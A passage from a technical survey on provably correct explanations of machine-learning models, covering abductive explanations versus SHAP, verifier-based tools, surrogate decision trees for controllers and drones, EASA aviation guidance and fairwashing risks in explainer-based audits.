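Each proof covers only inputs that share the feature values it holds fixed. A proof that fixes "unsigned" and "packed" covers every unsigned, packed file, but one that fixes a network flow's duration at exactly 8.96 seconds covers hardly any other flow.

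### SHAP scores for the same file

SHAP explains the packed, unsigned file differently. If malicious counts as 1 and benign as 0, and all eight combinations of features are equally likely, the average output is 0.375. The file's SHAP values add up to 0.625, the difference between that average and the file's output of 1.

| Feature of this file | SHAP value | In the abductive explanation? |
|---|---|---|
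| Unsigned | 0.417 | Yes |
| Packed | 0.292 | Yes |
| No network functions | −0.083 | No |

The last feature receives a nonzero score even though it cannot affect the verdict on any unsigned, packed file. In two of the six possible orders, SHAP reveals this feature first, and the expected output falls from 3/8 to 1/4. In one order, SHAP reveals it just after the missing signature, and the expected output falls from 3/4 to 1/2. In the other three orders, revealing it changes nothing. The feature's score is the average change over all six orders, (2 × (−1/8) + (−1/4)) / 6, or −1/12.

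The features here are independent and the calculation is exact, so neither correlation nor sampling error causes the score. It comes from unpacked files, for which network functions do matter. Researchers in formal explanation, including Huang and Marques-Silva, have criticised SHAP for misleading attributions. The value is correct as an average contribution, but it is a wrong guide to which features this verdict depends on. The ranking also doesn't show how many of the top features are enough to settle the verdict. Here the first feature isn't enough by itself, because an unsigned file can still be benign.

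### Finding explanations with a solver

For a single decision tree, a program can check whether letting a feature vary could change the prediction by looking for a reachable leaf with a different label. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that deciding whether a partial list of feature values determines a tree's prediction takes polynomial time. Random forests and neural networks are harder to check, so the program has to pass each check to a solver or verifier.

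Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, apply the release procedure to neural networks. They also limit the claim to bounded changes, so a released feature may move by at most ε from its present value:

*for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for i in X and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i, then f(x) = f(v)*

For each pixel of an image, VeriX uses a verifier to check whether changing that pixel, together with those already released, can change the output. If the verifier proves that it cannot, VeriX releases the pixel. Otherwise, it holds the pixel and keeps the verifier's counterexample. VeriX starts with the pixels that seem to affect the output least, because random orders usually give larger sets of held pixels.

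On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε at 5% of the pixel range, the average explanation contained 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. On traffic signs, with ε at 0.5%, it contained 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. Wu and colleagues compared these explanations with those from Anchors, a faster method that picks out image segments without proof. After 1,000 attempts to alter each image outside its chosen segments, 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs still held.

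They also explained the output of a network that uses a wing camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline. Because the output is a number, the proof allowed it to vary by a small stated amount. The pixels held fixed mostly traced the centreline, which is what an engineer would want the network to rely on.

The size of an explanation is hard to interpret without knowing ε, the bound on how much the input may change. For one image of a zero, an ε of 1% gave an empty explanation because no change that small could alter the output. Wu and colleagues adopted the bound partly because unlimited changes would allow unrealistic inputs. It suits changes in brightness better than changes to malware, where a signature is either valid or not and an attacker can make large changes.

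### Network sizes and running times

Each check can take time exponential in the size of the network, and an image needs many checks. It is unsafe to release several features together after checking each one separately. For example, if an unsigned, packed file also imports network functions, the tree's verdict stays the same when either packing or network functions change, but not when both do.

FAME avoids this by using an over-approximation of the network to bound the combined effect of many released features. For one traffic-sign network, it held 322 pixels fixed on average and took 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, held 338 fixed and took 185 seconds. FAME's result is sound but may not be minimal, because the over-approximation may fail to prove that a pixel is irrelevant. Adding an exact final check did not reduce the average number of fixed pixels, and it raised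 the total time to 138 seconds.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tested larger networks. Their tool, FaVeX, reuses work from earlier checks and searches for counterexamples near those it has already found. The table gives averages for MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Pixels held | Time per image | Images tested |
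|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds | 100 |
| Three-layer convolutional | About 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Seven-layer convolutional | About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes | 3 |

For the largest network, the verifier found a counterexample for only 207 of the 457 held pixels. It ran out of time on the other 250 or so, some of which may be irrelevant. The designers of the two convolutional networks had trained them to resist small changes, so other networks of this size may be harder to explain.

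Proving explanations is harder still when changes are unlimited. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), VeriX failed on most image tasks when pixels could take any value and each hidden layer had 200 neurons, although it did well on medical data. The paper's own method produced explanations as large as hundreds of megabytes each, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. Even an explanation with 457 pixels can be viewed as a picture, which is easier than reading a list of 457 features from a program file.

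Developers can also choose a detector that is easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that add up separate functions of single features. The verifier can examine each small function alone, and the number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to functions of several features. It notes that verifiers still cannot handle state-of-the-art networks. It also notes that finding a minimum explanation for a general network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, roughly an NP-hard search in which every step needs another NP-hard check.

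### Explanations and evasion

An adversarial example is an altered input that changes a model's output. If an alteration leaves every feature in an abductive explanation unchanged, the proof guarantees that the output will stay the same. An adversarial example must therefore change at least one feature in each explanation.

The unsigned, packed file with network functions has two minimal explanations, and two minimal sets of changes would make the tree classify it as benign.

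| Sets that force "malicious" | Changes that make it "benign" |
|---|---|
| Unsigned, packed | Add a valid signature |
| Unsigned, network functions | Unpack the file and remove its network functions |

Every set on the left shares a feature with every set on the right. Each column also determines the other. The minimal sets of changes are exactly the minimal sets that include a feature from every explanation, and the explanations are exactly the minimal sets that include a feature from every set of changes. Mathematicians call this hitting-set duality. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a general version for combinations of feature values that force an output on any input, not just on one file.

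Their algorithm uses the duality to find all explanations. It proposes a smallest set that meets every counterexample found so far, and a solver checks whether this set forces the output. If so, the algorithm saves it as an explanation. If not, the solver returns an input with a different output, which the algorithm reduces to a new counterexample. The algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case because there may be exponentially many sets to list.

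Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks that distinguish fives from sixes in black-and-white images. In one image of a five, they let only 20 pixels change. Any one of these pixels, if black, was enough to force the answer "five", so there were 20 explanations of one pixel each. The only counterexample made all 20 pixels white, and the network then answered "six".

A single proved explanation rules out some evasions. An attacker who keeps the file unsigned and packed cannot evade detection by changing its network functions. A complete list of explanations also gives every minimal way to evade the tree, so the defender can judge which would be easiest for the attacker. The guarantee covers only changes within the domain of the proof. With VeriX, an attacker who changes a feature outside the explanation by more than ε may still succeed.

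The duality also lets researchers reuse existing software. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that tools built to find adversarial examples within a given distance can also compute abductive explanations for that distance.

### Proved explanations of 5G intrusion alerts

Few studies apply logic-based explanations to security. In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) say they know of no earlier realistic test of them in intrusion detection. They trained detectors of 100 boosted trees on three datasets and explained 268 correct alerts with SHAP and with VoTE-XAI, which applies the release procedure to tree ensembles.

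| Dataset | Features | Features with positive SHAP values | Features in one proved explanation | SHAP time | VoTE-XAI time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 | 0.032 s | 0.002 s |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 | 0.034 s | 0.0017 s |
| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 | 0.030 s | 0.001 s |

The times come from a larger set of 3,600 alerts. Explanations could therefore be proved fast enough to explain alerts in real time, at least for detectors of this kind. The size comparison favors VoTE-XAI because the SHAP count includes every feature with a positive score, however small. An explanation with 41 features would also take an analyst a long time to read.

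Finding all minimal explanations took between 0.5 and 9 seconds per alert on 5G-NIDD. On MSA, it took about 17 hours on average for one attack type, so Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani set a one-hour limit.

On 5G-NIDD, a feature called Seq appeared in every minimal explanation for seven of the eight attack types. By the duality, some change to Seq alone would have changed the verdict on each of those alerts to benign. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani do not draw this conclusion. They describe Seq as the flow's sequence number, which supports the earlier suspicion that it is a counter and a spurious feature. SHAP also ranked Seq highly, but a high rank does not prove that changing the feature can change the verdict.

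The two methods gave different results for dTtl, the "time to live" value of packets from the destination. It appeared in at least 83% of minimal explanations for several attacks, but its average SHAP value was zero for most of them. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani treat such cases as a weakness of SHAP. However, a feature can appear in many minimal explanations without affecting the score much.

Some of the proofs may also need dTtl fixed only to rule out impossible flows. Another feature in the dataset, dHops, is defined as 255 − dTtl, but VoTE-XAI's definition lets either change without the other. It also lets total bytes differ from the sum of bytes sent and received. Proofs that cover these impossible flows are still valid for real ones, but they may fix more features than real traffic requires. Adding these equations to the domain could make the explanations smaller, but would also complicate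 each check.

*IDSForge* uses the same rules to detect attacks and to explain them, so it needs no separate explainer. For each alert, it lists the conditions that the flow violates in the nearest rule for benign traffic. This list is exact for that one rule, but it is not necessarily an abductive explanation, because a flow with the same violations could satisfy a different rule and pass as benign. The detector for the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset has 15,850 rules, and an abductive explanation would have to include at least one violated condition from every rule that applies to the flow's destination.

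For malware, the closest work is *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (Anthony and colleagues, 2024), which describes networks that produce logical formulas as explanations. It builds the formula for a whole class by statistically selecting the most important formulas for individual samples and joining them. Such a formula can be easy to read, but it lacks the guarantee of an abductive explanation unless a solver also proves that it forces the detector's output.

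## How safety-critical engineering uses verified surrogates

A controller for a robot or an aircraft influences its own later inputs through its actions, unlike a detector, which labels each input separately. Engineers therefore want to prove properties of whole runs, such as that a pole never falls or that two drones never collide. Such proofs are often impractical for a neural network, so researchers prove the property on a surrogate, usually a decision tree.

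Once engineers have proved a property of the surrogate tree, they can replace the network with the tree as the machine's controller, so the proof applies to the controller in use. Or they can keep the network and argue that the property carries over from the tree. The proof depends on how closely the tree matches the network only if they keep the network.

### Training a tree to replace a network

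Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method for turning a network into a tree. The network is a policy, meaning that it chooses an action in each state, and it has learned from rewards through reinforcement learning. VIPER repeats four steps:

1. It runs the system several times and records the states visited. The network is in control in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round.
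2. It asks the network which action it would choose in each recorded state.
3. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and draws a sample in which the states where a mistake costs most appear most often.
4. It trains a new decision tree on the sample.

VIPER lets the tree take control during training because a small mistake can lead the tree to states that the network never visits. A tree trained only on the network's runs would have no examples to follow in those states. At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in cross-validation.

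The weight of a state *s* in the third step is:

*weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)*

*V(s)* is the total future reward if the network keeps control from state *s*. *Q(s, a)* is the total if the system first takes action *a* and the network then takes over. The weight of a state is *V(s)* minus the lowest *Q(s, a)* over all actions. Suppose that when the ball is far away, the network would score 20 more points, or 19.9 after the worst possible move. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might reduce the total from 20 to 5. The weights are 0.1 and 15, so the second state is 150 times as likely to enter the sample.

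Plain fidelity counts a disagreement the same in every state. Bastani and colleagues show how misleading this can be with an example that amounts to a corridor. The best policy walks left and takes a side exit just before the end, earning *T* points. A policy that always walks left matches it everywhere except at the exit but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees with it almost everywhere and earns nearly *T* points.

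The weighting also produces smaller trees. On the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a tree trained in the same way without weights needed 7,967. The trees' inputs were positions and speeds rather than screen pixels.

### What the proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues checked three properties. Correctness means the controller never reaches a forbidden state. Stability means the system settles at its goal from any nearby starting point. Robustness means small changes to a state do not change the chosen action.

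| System | Tree | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy version of Pong | 31 nodes before repair | Never loses, after repair | Assumes a minimum vertical ball speed |
| Pole on a cart moving right | 3 nodes | Pole stays up | First ten steps, linear approximation of the physics |
| Pole on a cart held in place | 3 nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf | Settles from small deviations | Polynomial approximation of the physics |
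| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Same action within a distance of 0.5 to 2.8 | Five states only |

In the toy game, a wall replaces the opponent and the ball never loses speed. Bastani and colleagues therefore only had to prove that any ball falling from the top half of the screen will be travelling upwards again within 40 steps, because it then returns to the top half and the argument repeats. The game and the tree are both linear within each of finitely many regions, so they could write the claim as a logical formula and have the solver Z3 search for a starting state that violates it.

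Z3 found a counterexample. The tree had achieved the maximum score in simulated play, but when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One added a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region, and the other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 proved that with either repair, the controller never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

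The original network did not have this fault, so a designer who read the tree as an explanation of the network would have wrongly blamed the network for it. But the tree was replacing the network, so it had to be repaired, and it did not matter that the added node made the two differ. Bastani and colleagues note that the network may have had other faults that they had no way of knowing about.

The original network and the tree extracted from it both had perfect scores, because the reward required only that the pole stay up, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to imitate a controller designed with standard control theory. They then found a Lyapunov function for the new tree, a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the goal and always falls as the system moves. Finding one proves that the system settles, in this case from any starting state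 in which each variable is within 0.03 of its target.

The robustness of the decision tree extracted by VIPER at a given state was measured as the distance from that state to the nearest leaf with a different action. Calculating this took under three seconds per state. The verifier Reluplex, run on a neural network at five of the same states, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. VIPER had not extracted the tree from this network, so the times compare two types of controller rather than two versions of one policy.

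### Longer proofs and smaller trees

Checking only ten steps missed failures in the cart-and-pole problem. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained 21 new trees with VIPER for a standard version of the problem and examined three with high scores. All three passed the ten-step check, but two had real failures before step 200. For one tree, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to failure, so a test of 1,000 random starts would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a state.

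VESPA checks further ahead by tracking sets of states. It starts with a box containing every possible starting state, splits the box along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action, and moves each piece forward one step under that action. The moved pieces slightly over-approximate the states the system can reach, so if they all stay in the safe region, the tree is safe for that step. If a piece leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back to earlier states and retrains the tree from there. VESPA works on any suitable tree, but König and colleagues mostly used trees trained directly by reinforcement learning rather than trees trained to imitate a network.

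On the cart and pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No tree reached 200, and 40 of 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. In a second problem, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. VESPA proved that the car would reach its goal within 200 steps from every permitted start in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 when the retraining used ordinary starting states instead of counterexamples. Counterexamples helped, but repeated training and checking accounted for much of the improvement.

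Other researchers start from a controller that a model checker has calculated. A model checker is a program that works out which states a system can reach and with what probability. The controller may be a table with millions of rows. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, describe a tool that replaces the table with a tree whose performance is provably close to the best possible:

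*|value of the tree − best possible value| ≤ ε*

The value might be the probability that a robot reaches a repair site without hitting an obstacle. In one small example, a tree that reproduced the full controller had 33 nodes. Leaving out states that the robot never reaches, along with similar reductions, cut this to 21 without lowering the probability of success. When Kinská and colleagues allowed the probability to fall by up to 0.001, a five-node tree was enough. It sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. A designer can read this tree easily, but in many states it chooses different actions from the original controller. It can do so because the guarantee covers the probability of success, not each action.

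### Keeping the network in control

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) verified decision trees but left the neural networks in control. In its simulation, drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. Each drone sees only its surroundings, sends one of 128 possible messages to nearby drones, and then stays put or moves one square. A run lasts at most 200 steps.

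Farooq and Iqbal trained a decision tree for each drone on 100,000 of the network's decisions. Given only the drone's raw observations, the trees matched the network on 78.2% of decisions. With 50 features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, agreement rose to 97.9% for teams of five, measured on 20,000 decisions held out from training. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, far too many to follow, so they suggest that auditors read only the branches that lead to likely collisions.

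Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, and checked 18 properties. The trees met the required threshold for all five safety properties but failed two of the other 13. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes to see whether the same rates held for them.

| Property | Required | Tree model | Network in simulation |
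|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Any drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team makes a coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Team captures all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The network did better on all three safety rates in the table, by at most 0.6 percentage points. The comparison leaves out the other two safety properties, which concern deadlock and staying in contact. The gaps were larger for teamwork, up to 4.4 points. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the disagreements occurred, with 68% in crowded areas but only 7% in states where a drone was within two squares of another. That 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often drones come so close. If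 they do so in only 1% of states, the trees are less faithful there than elsewhere.

The verified rates in the "tree model" column are also uncertain, because PRISM calculated them from a model that includes estimates. At each leaf, the model assumes that the drone sometimes takes a random action instead of the tree's choice. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal examined two drones at a time and estimated the behaviour of the others from 1,000 simulated episodes. They added up the collision probabilities for all pairs, which gives a valid upper limit if each pair's probability is correct.

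Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their estimates err on the safe side, and one of their arguments about the possible error fails. For seven drones, the collision probabilities add up to 0.41%. They allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points in each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in all, and conclude that the total would still be well below the 1% threshold, but it would be 2.09%. The real error was probably much smaller, since the simulated rate was 0.38%.

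### How much disagreement a safety property can survive

A short argument gives a guaranteed limit for the network. Suppose that the tree breaks a safety rule with probability *p* over *T* steps. Run one copy of the system under the tree and another under the network, with the same starting state and the same chance events. Until the tree and the network first choose different actions, the two runs are identical. The network can therefore break the rule only if the tree does too, or if they disagree at some step. The chance of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, so:

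*Pr[network breaks the rule] ≤ p + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = p + Tε*

Here *ε₁* is the probability of a disagreement in the state reached at the first step, *ε₂* at the second, and so on, and *ε* is their average. With the drones' collision rate of 0.3% and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the limit is 99.0% after 47 steps and passes 100% at 48, where it becomes uninformative.

Farooq and Iqbal state the same bound, with *H* in place of *T*. For their 200 steps, the bound is 4.2. They acknowledge that this is useless as a limit on a probability, which can't exceed 1, so they rely on simulation.

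Their bound also omits a factor for team size. The 2.1% is the rate for one drone, but a different action by any drone can change what happens to the others. For a team of *N* drones, the argument gives a bound of *p + NTε*, which passes 100% at the tenth step with five drones.

The states used to measure *ε* must come from runs of the system under either the network or the tree. Either will do because the two runs are the same until the network and tree first disagree. Farooq and Iqbal used states from recorded episodes, apparently with the network in control and with starting positions drawn uniformly from the grid. If an operator launched the drones in a tight cluster, they would visit other states and *ε* could be higher. Farooq and Iqbal say their guarantees do not cover such starts.

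The bound guarantees a collision rate below 1% for five drones over 200 steps only if the trees disagree with the networks on at most 7 decisions in a million. The measured disagreement rate is 3,000 times higher. A designer would need to test about 428,000 independent decisions without a mismatch to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, according to the formula for random testing.

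The bound is so weak because it counts every disagreement as an accident. A result that Bastani and colleagues proved for rewards suggests a better one. Applied to accidents, it says that the network's risk equals the tree's risk plus the expected sum of the extra risks the network takes along the way. The extra risk at a step is the change in the probability of an accident if the network chooses the current action and the tree makes every later choice. It is zero whenever they agree. If no disagreement adds more than *c*, then:

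*Pr[network breaks the rule] ≤ p + Tεc*

If *c* were 0.1 percentage points, the limit for one drone over 200 steps would be 0.3% + 0.42%, or 0.72%. A model checker could in principle find *c* by calculating the tree's risk after each possible action. Farooq and Iqbal leave tighter bounds of this general kind to future work.

Without such a bound, the evidence that the networks rarely cause collisions comes from the 10,000 simulated episodes, which would support the same conclusion even if nobody had built the trees. The trees still help show which features influence a drone's choices, and PRISM can recalculate their rates for new starting positions, but neither use proves anything about the networks.

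### Checking the network without a surrogate

When a system has a manageable number of states, a model checker can examine the network itself instead of a surrogate. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses a tool called COOL-MC, which runs the network in every state the system can reach and records the chosen action. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability that the whole system meets a requirement. The result doesn't depend on how closely a surrogate matches the network, because the network made every decision.

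Gross applied this to small networks whose weights a language model had written directly. In one run, the language model edited the weights to make the network match a dataset of optimal actions more closely. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met its safety requirement. After Storm reported the failure, the language model corrected the weights in one round. A network can therefore match nearly all the optimal actions in a dataset and still be unsafe because of the few it gets wrong.

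Farooq and Iqbal considered tools of this kind but rejected them because they handle only single agents. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of drones, and each drone's choice depends on messages from the others. Surrogates are most attractive in such cases, but these are also the cases where it is hardest to show that a surrogate's properties carry over to the original model.

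### What European aviation guidance asks of explanations

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of a concept paper setting out what it expects from developers of machine learning systems. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It is not binding, but it gives companies an early view of what EASA may require for approval.

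In the paper, EASA asks a company to identify everyone who needs explanations during development and after an incident, such as engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. The company should then state what each group needs and document the methods that will provide it. At a minimum, explanations should help clarify how inputs lead to outputs, detect remaining bias and support the case that the system has no unintended behaviour. EASA's example methods include saliency maps and local approximations, a family that includes LIME.

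None of these development objectives requires an explainer to be equivalent to the model or sets a minimum fidelity. EASA relies mainly on what it calls learning assurance, which includes managing the data, testing performance and checking that the system behaves properly throughout its stated operating conditions. It describes explainability as "impractical" without the confidence that this work provides. Explanations therefore add to the evidence from testing but cannot replace it.

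Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need explanations that help them decide whether to act on a system's output. EASA lists five qualities these explanations should have: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The right amount of detail depends on the task and the user's expertise. The system should also indicate the level of confidence in its output and monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed.

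In EASA's requirements, a "surrogate model" is not an explainer but a fast model, often a learned one, that approximates a slow and detailed simulation, for example of the physics of an aircraft. The company should record how accurate the detailed simulation is and deal with the extra uncertainty that the approximation introduces. If the fast model replaces the simulation completely, its accuracy should match the simulation's credibility, or the company should compensate for the difference. EASA therefore requires known accuracy but allows the two models to give different outputs.

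Of these objectives, the one closest to requiring equivalence concerns two versions of the same model. After training, engineers convert a model into a form that can run on aircraft hardware, and may change its arithmetic to make it faster. EASA asks the company to list the properties that the conversion must preserve and to verify that it has preserved them. EASA expects this to require specific methods such as formal proof, but allows for stated tolerances. A company could meet this objective with a converted model that gives slightly different outputs, as long as the listed properties still hold.

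A company that replaced a network with a VIPER tree would presumably seek approval for the tree, since the tree would run on the aircraft. The network would matter only as part of the tree's training. If the company kept the network, it would have to show that the network itself performs safely. A proof about a tree would need further evidence that it also holds for the network.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026, it opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, the technique behind VIPER's networks and the drones, and covers systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

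In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". EASA also proposed that an AI-based tool used by aviation organisations may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should go through a qualification process that reflects the risk. This principle might apply to a learned surrogate used as evidence of safety. Its developers would then have to justify relying on it, but could do so without proving equivalence.

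Industry bodies are also writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft systems (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but the target in a EUROCAE listing was 31 December 2026.

### From demonstrations to certified systems

The systems in this research are far from certified aircraft equipment. VIPER's controllers played games and solved benchmark control problems in simulation, and Farooq and Iqbal's drones moved between the squares of a simulated grid. Real drones would require dividing continuous positions and speeds into cells, which Farooq and Iqbal expect could multiply the number of states by 10 to 100. They also recommend monitoring the drones in operation, because advance checks may not cover the conditions the drones meet.

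EASA's concept paper includes examples closer to practice, such as a system that guides landings from camera images and another that taxis an aircraft automatically. EASA worked on these with Daedalean and Boeing, but describes them as demonstrators to which it has only partly applied the guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a similar process to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system compressed into a neural network. The paper's main result is a more detailed description of the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. Any claim that a surrogate matches such a network, or shares its safety properties, would need a similar description to define where the claim applies.

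## Does verification require equivalence?

An engineer who puts a verified tree in control of a machine doesn't need it to match the network it came from. Security teams usually keep the black-box detector and examine an explanation of it, so they need some link between the two. Nadeem and colleagues hold that the link must be equivalence, and that verification with a surrogate is otherwise not meaningful. They state this conclusion briefly. A fuller version of the argument runs as follows:

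1. The designer examines an explainer and infers something about the detector.
2. The inference is sound only for inputs on which the explainer and the detector agree.
3. A security property has to hold on inputs that an attacker chooses.
4. Agreement on a sample does not show agreement on those inputs.
5. The designer therefore has to establish agreement on every input the attacker can reach.

Rare disagreements between a model and its surrogate matter more when there is an attacker. If a surrogate of a film recommender is wrong about one user in a thousand, the error matters little because nobody is trying to trigger it. But an attacker who finds the one network flow in a thousand on which a detector behaves differently from its surrogate can send that flow repeatedly.

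The conclusion covers only inputs the attacker can produce. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give some idea of how much this restriction excludes. They attacked a neural network with two standard methods that make small changes to a flow's features, then corrected any changes that broke protocol rules. The correction lowered the success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% for one method and from 74.6% to 58.8% for the other, so most of the successful attacks still worked. An attacker who searched only among valid flows might do better, because these attacks ignored the rules until the correction. However, some of the corrected flows may be impossible to produce with real packets.

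### Explanations and verdicts that change independently

Research on attacks shows that an explanation need not change when a detector's behaviour changes, so a designer cannot assume it is reliable for unfamiliar inputs. Nadeem and colleagues conclude from this research that small changes to an input can drastically alter both the prediction and the explanation, and that an attacker can also change either one while the other stays the same. Malware authors could therefore evade a detector and hide which features they had altered to do it.

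Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, measured one of these effects on a detector of phishing websites. They made small changes designed to alter LIME's explanations but not the detector's verdicts. Every verdict stayed the same, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new explanations was only 0.131, where 1 means that the features kept the same relative weights and 0 means that the weights are unrelated. Explanations can also shift without an attacker. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, distinguishes this instability from deliberate manipulation and notes that having an explanation is no evidence that it is reliable.

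Explanations for two similar inputs can differ and both be correct, because a model can give the same verdict for different reasons, as when the inputs fall into different leaves of a decision tree. An explanation that stays the same while the verdict changes is more troubling, because it cannot account for the change. In that case, an analyst comparing the explanations for a detected file and an altered copy that escaped detection would see no difference.

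Making explainers more robust helps only up to a point. Counterfactual explanations describe changes to an input that would alter the model's output. Nadeem and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that a robust explainer of this kind will, for some inputs, suggest changes that do not alter the output. Those inputs may never occur in practice, though.

These results support the claim that a sample provides little evidence about inputs an attacker chooses. They do not show that equivalence would solve this problem, because most of them concern attributions, which do not produce outputs that can be compared with the model's.

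### Acceptable explanations for unacceptable models

Fairwashing is using an acceptable explanation to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes finding an interpretable surrogate that approximates a black-box model but is fairer, and showing the surrogate to an auditor. The surrogate can have high fidelity because the model's unfairness may depend on a small share of its decisions.

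Suppose a bank's model approves 200 of 500 applicants (40%) in group A and 100 of 500 (20%) in group B. A surrogate that approves 25 fewer people in group A and 25 more in group B has approval rates of 35% and 25%. This reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to 10, but the surrogate matches the model on 950 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) trained four types of black-box model on each of four real datasets, then looked for the most faithful surrogates within a limit on unfairness. They measured unfairness in four ways, including the difference in approval rates used above. The table shows the fidelity of logistic regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the model.

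| Dataset | Decision | Fidelity exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 92% |
| Marketing | Whether a bank customer will subscribe to a deposit | 96% |
| COMPAS | Whether an offender will reoffend | 81% |
| Default Credit | Whether a card holder will default | 90% |

Fidelity was only slightly lower than for surrogates built without the limit. Aïvodji and colleagues found that it stayed about the same on people whose data was not used to build the surrogate, and even when they compared the surrogate with a different black-box model. An auditor therefore could not expect to expose the surrogate by testing its fidelity on new people.

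An equivalent surrogate cannot mislead in this way, because it gives every applicant the same decision as the model and so has the same gap between groups. This is the best support for the equivalence argument. If surrogates with nearly the same fidelity can differ by half in how unfair they are, even an honest designer who extracts just one may happen to get one that makes the model look fairer than it is. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a chosen fidelity. A detector's designer could do the same for another property, such as reliance on the source port. If the property varies widely among equally faithful surrogates, none of them can show whether the detector has it.

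Faults in an attack detector may be easier to hide than faults in a bank's model, because attacks are so rare that a surrogate can match 99.99% of the detector's verdicts and still be wrong about every attack.

Some explainers can be deceived in a different way because they query the model on artificial inputs. Researchers have built models that are biased on real data but appear unbiased in LIME and SHAP explanations, because the models behave differently on the unrealistic inputs those methods create. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that tests of explanations have the same weakness. If a fidelity score depends on the model's outputs for invalid inputs, two models that behave identically on valid inputs can get different scores.

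*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a more general limit. Any explanation method that meets certain natural conditions will be unable to tell a fair model from an unfair one on some datasets and models. The survey adds that auditing explanations can still be useful in practice. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) presents AXE, a test of how accurately an explanation's top-ranked features predict the model's outputs. In the paper's experiments, AXE exposed a leading fairwashing attack. However, features can predict a model's outputs without being the ones the model relies on. The three bytes in TRUSTEE's tree for the VPN detector predicted every output on the test data, so AXE would presumably have rated them highly.

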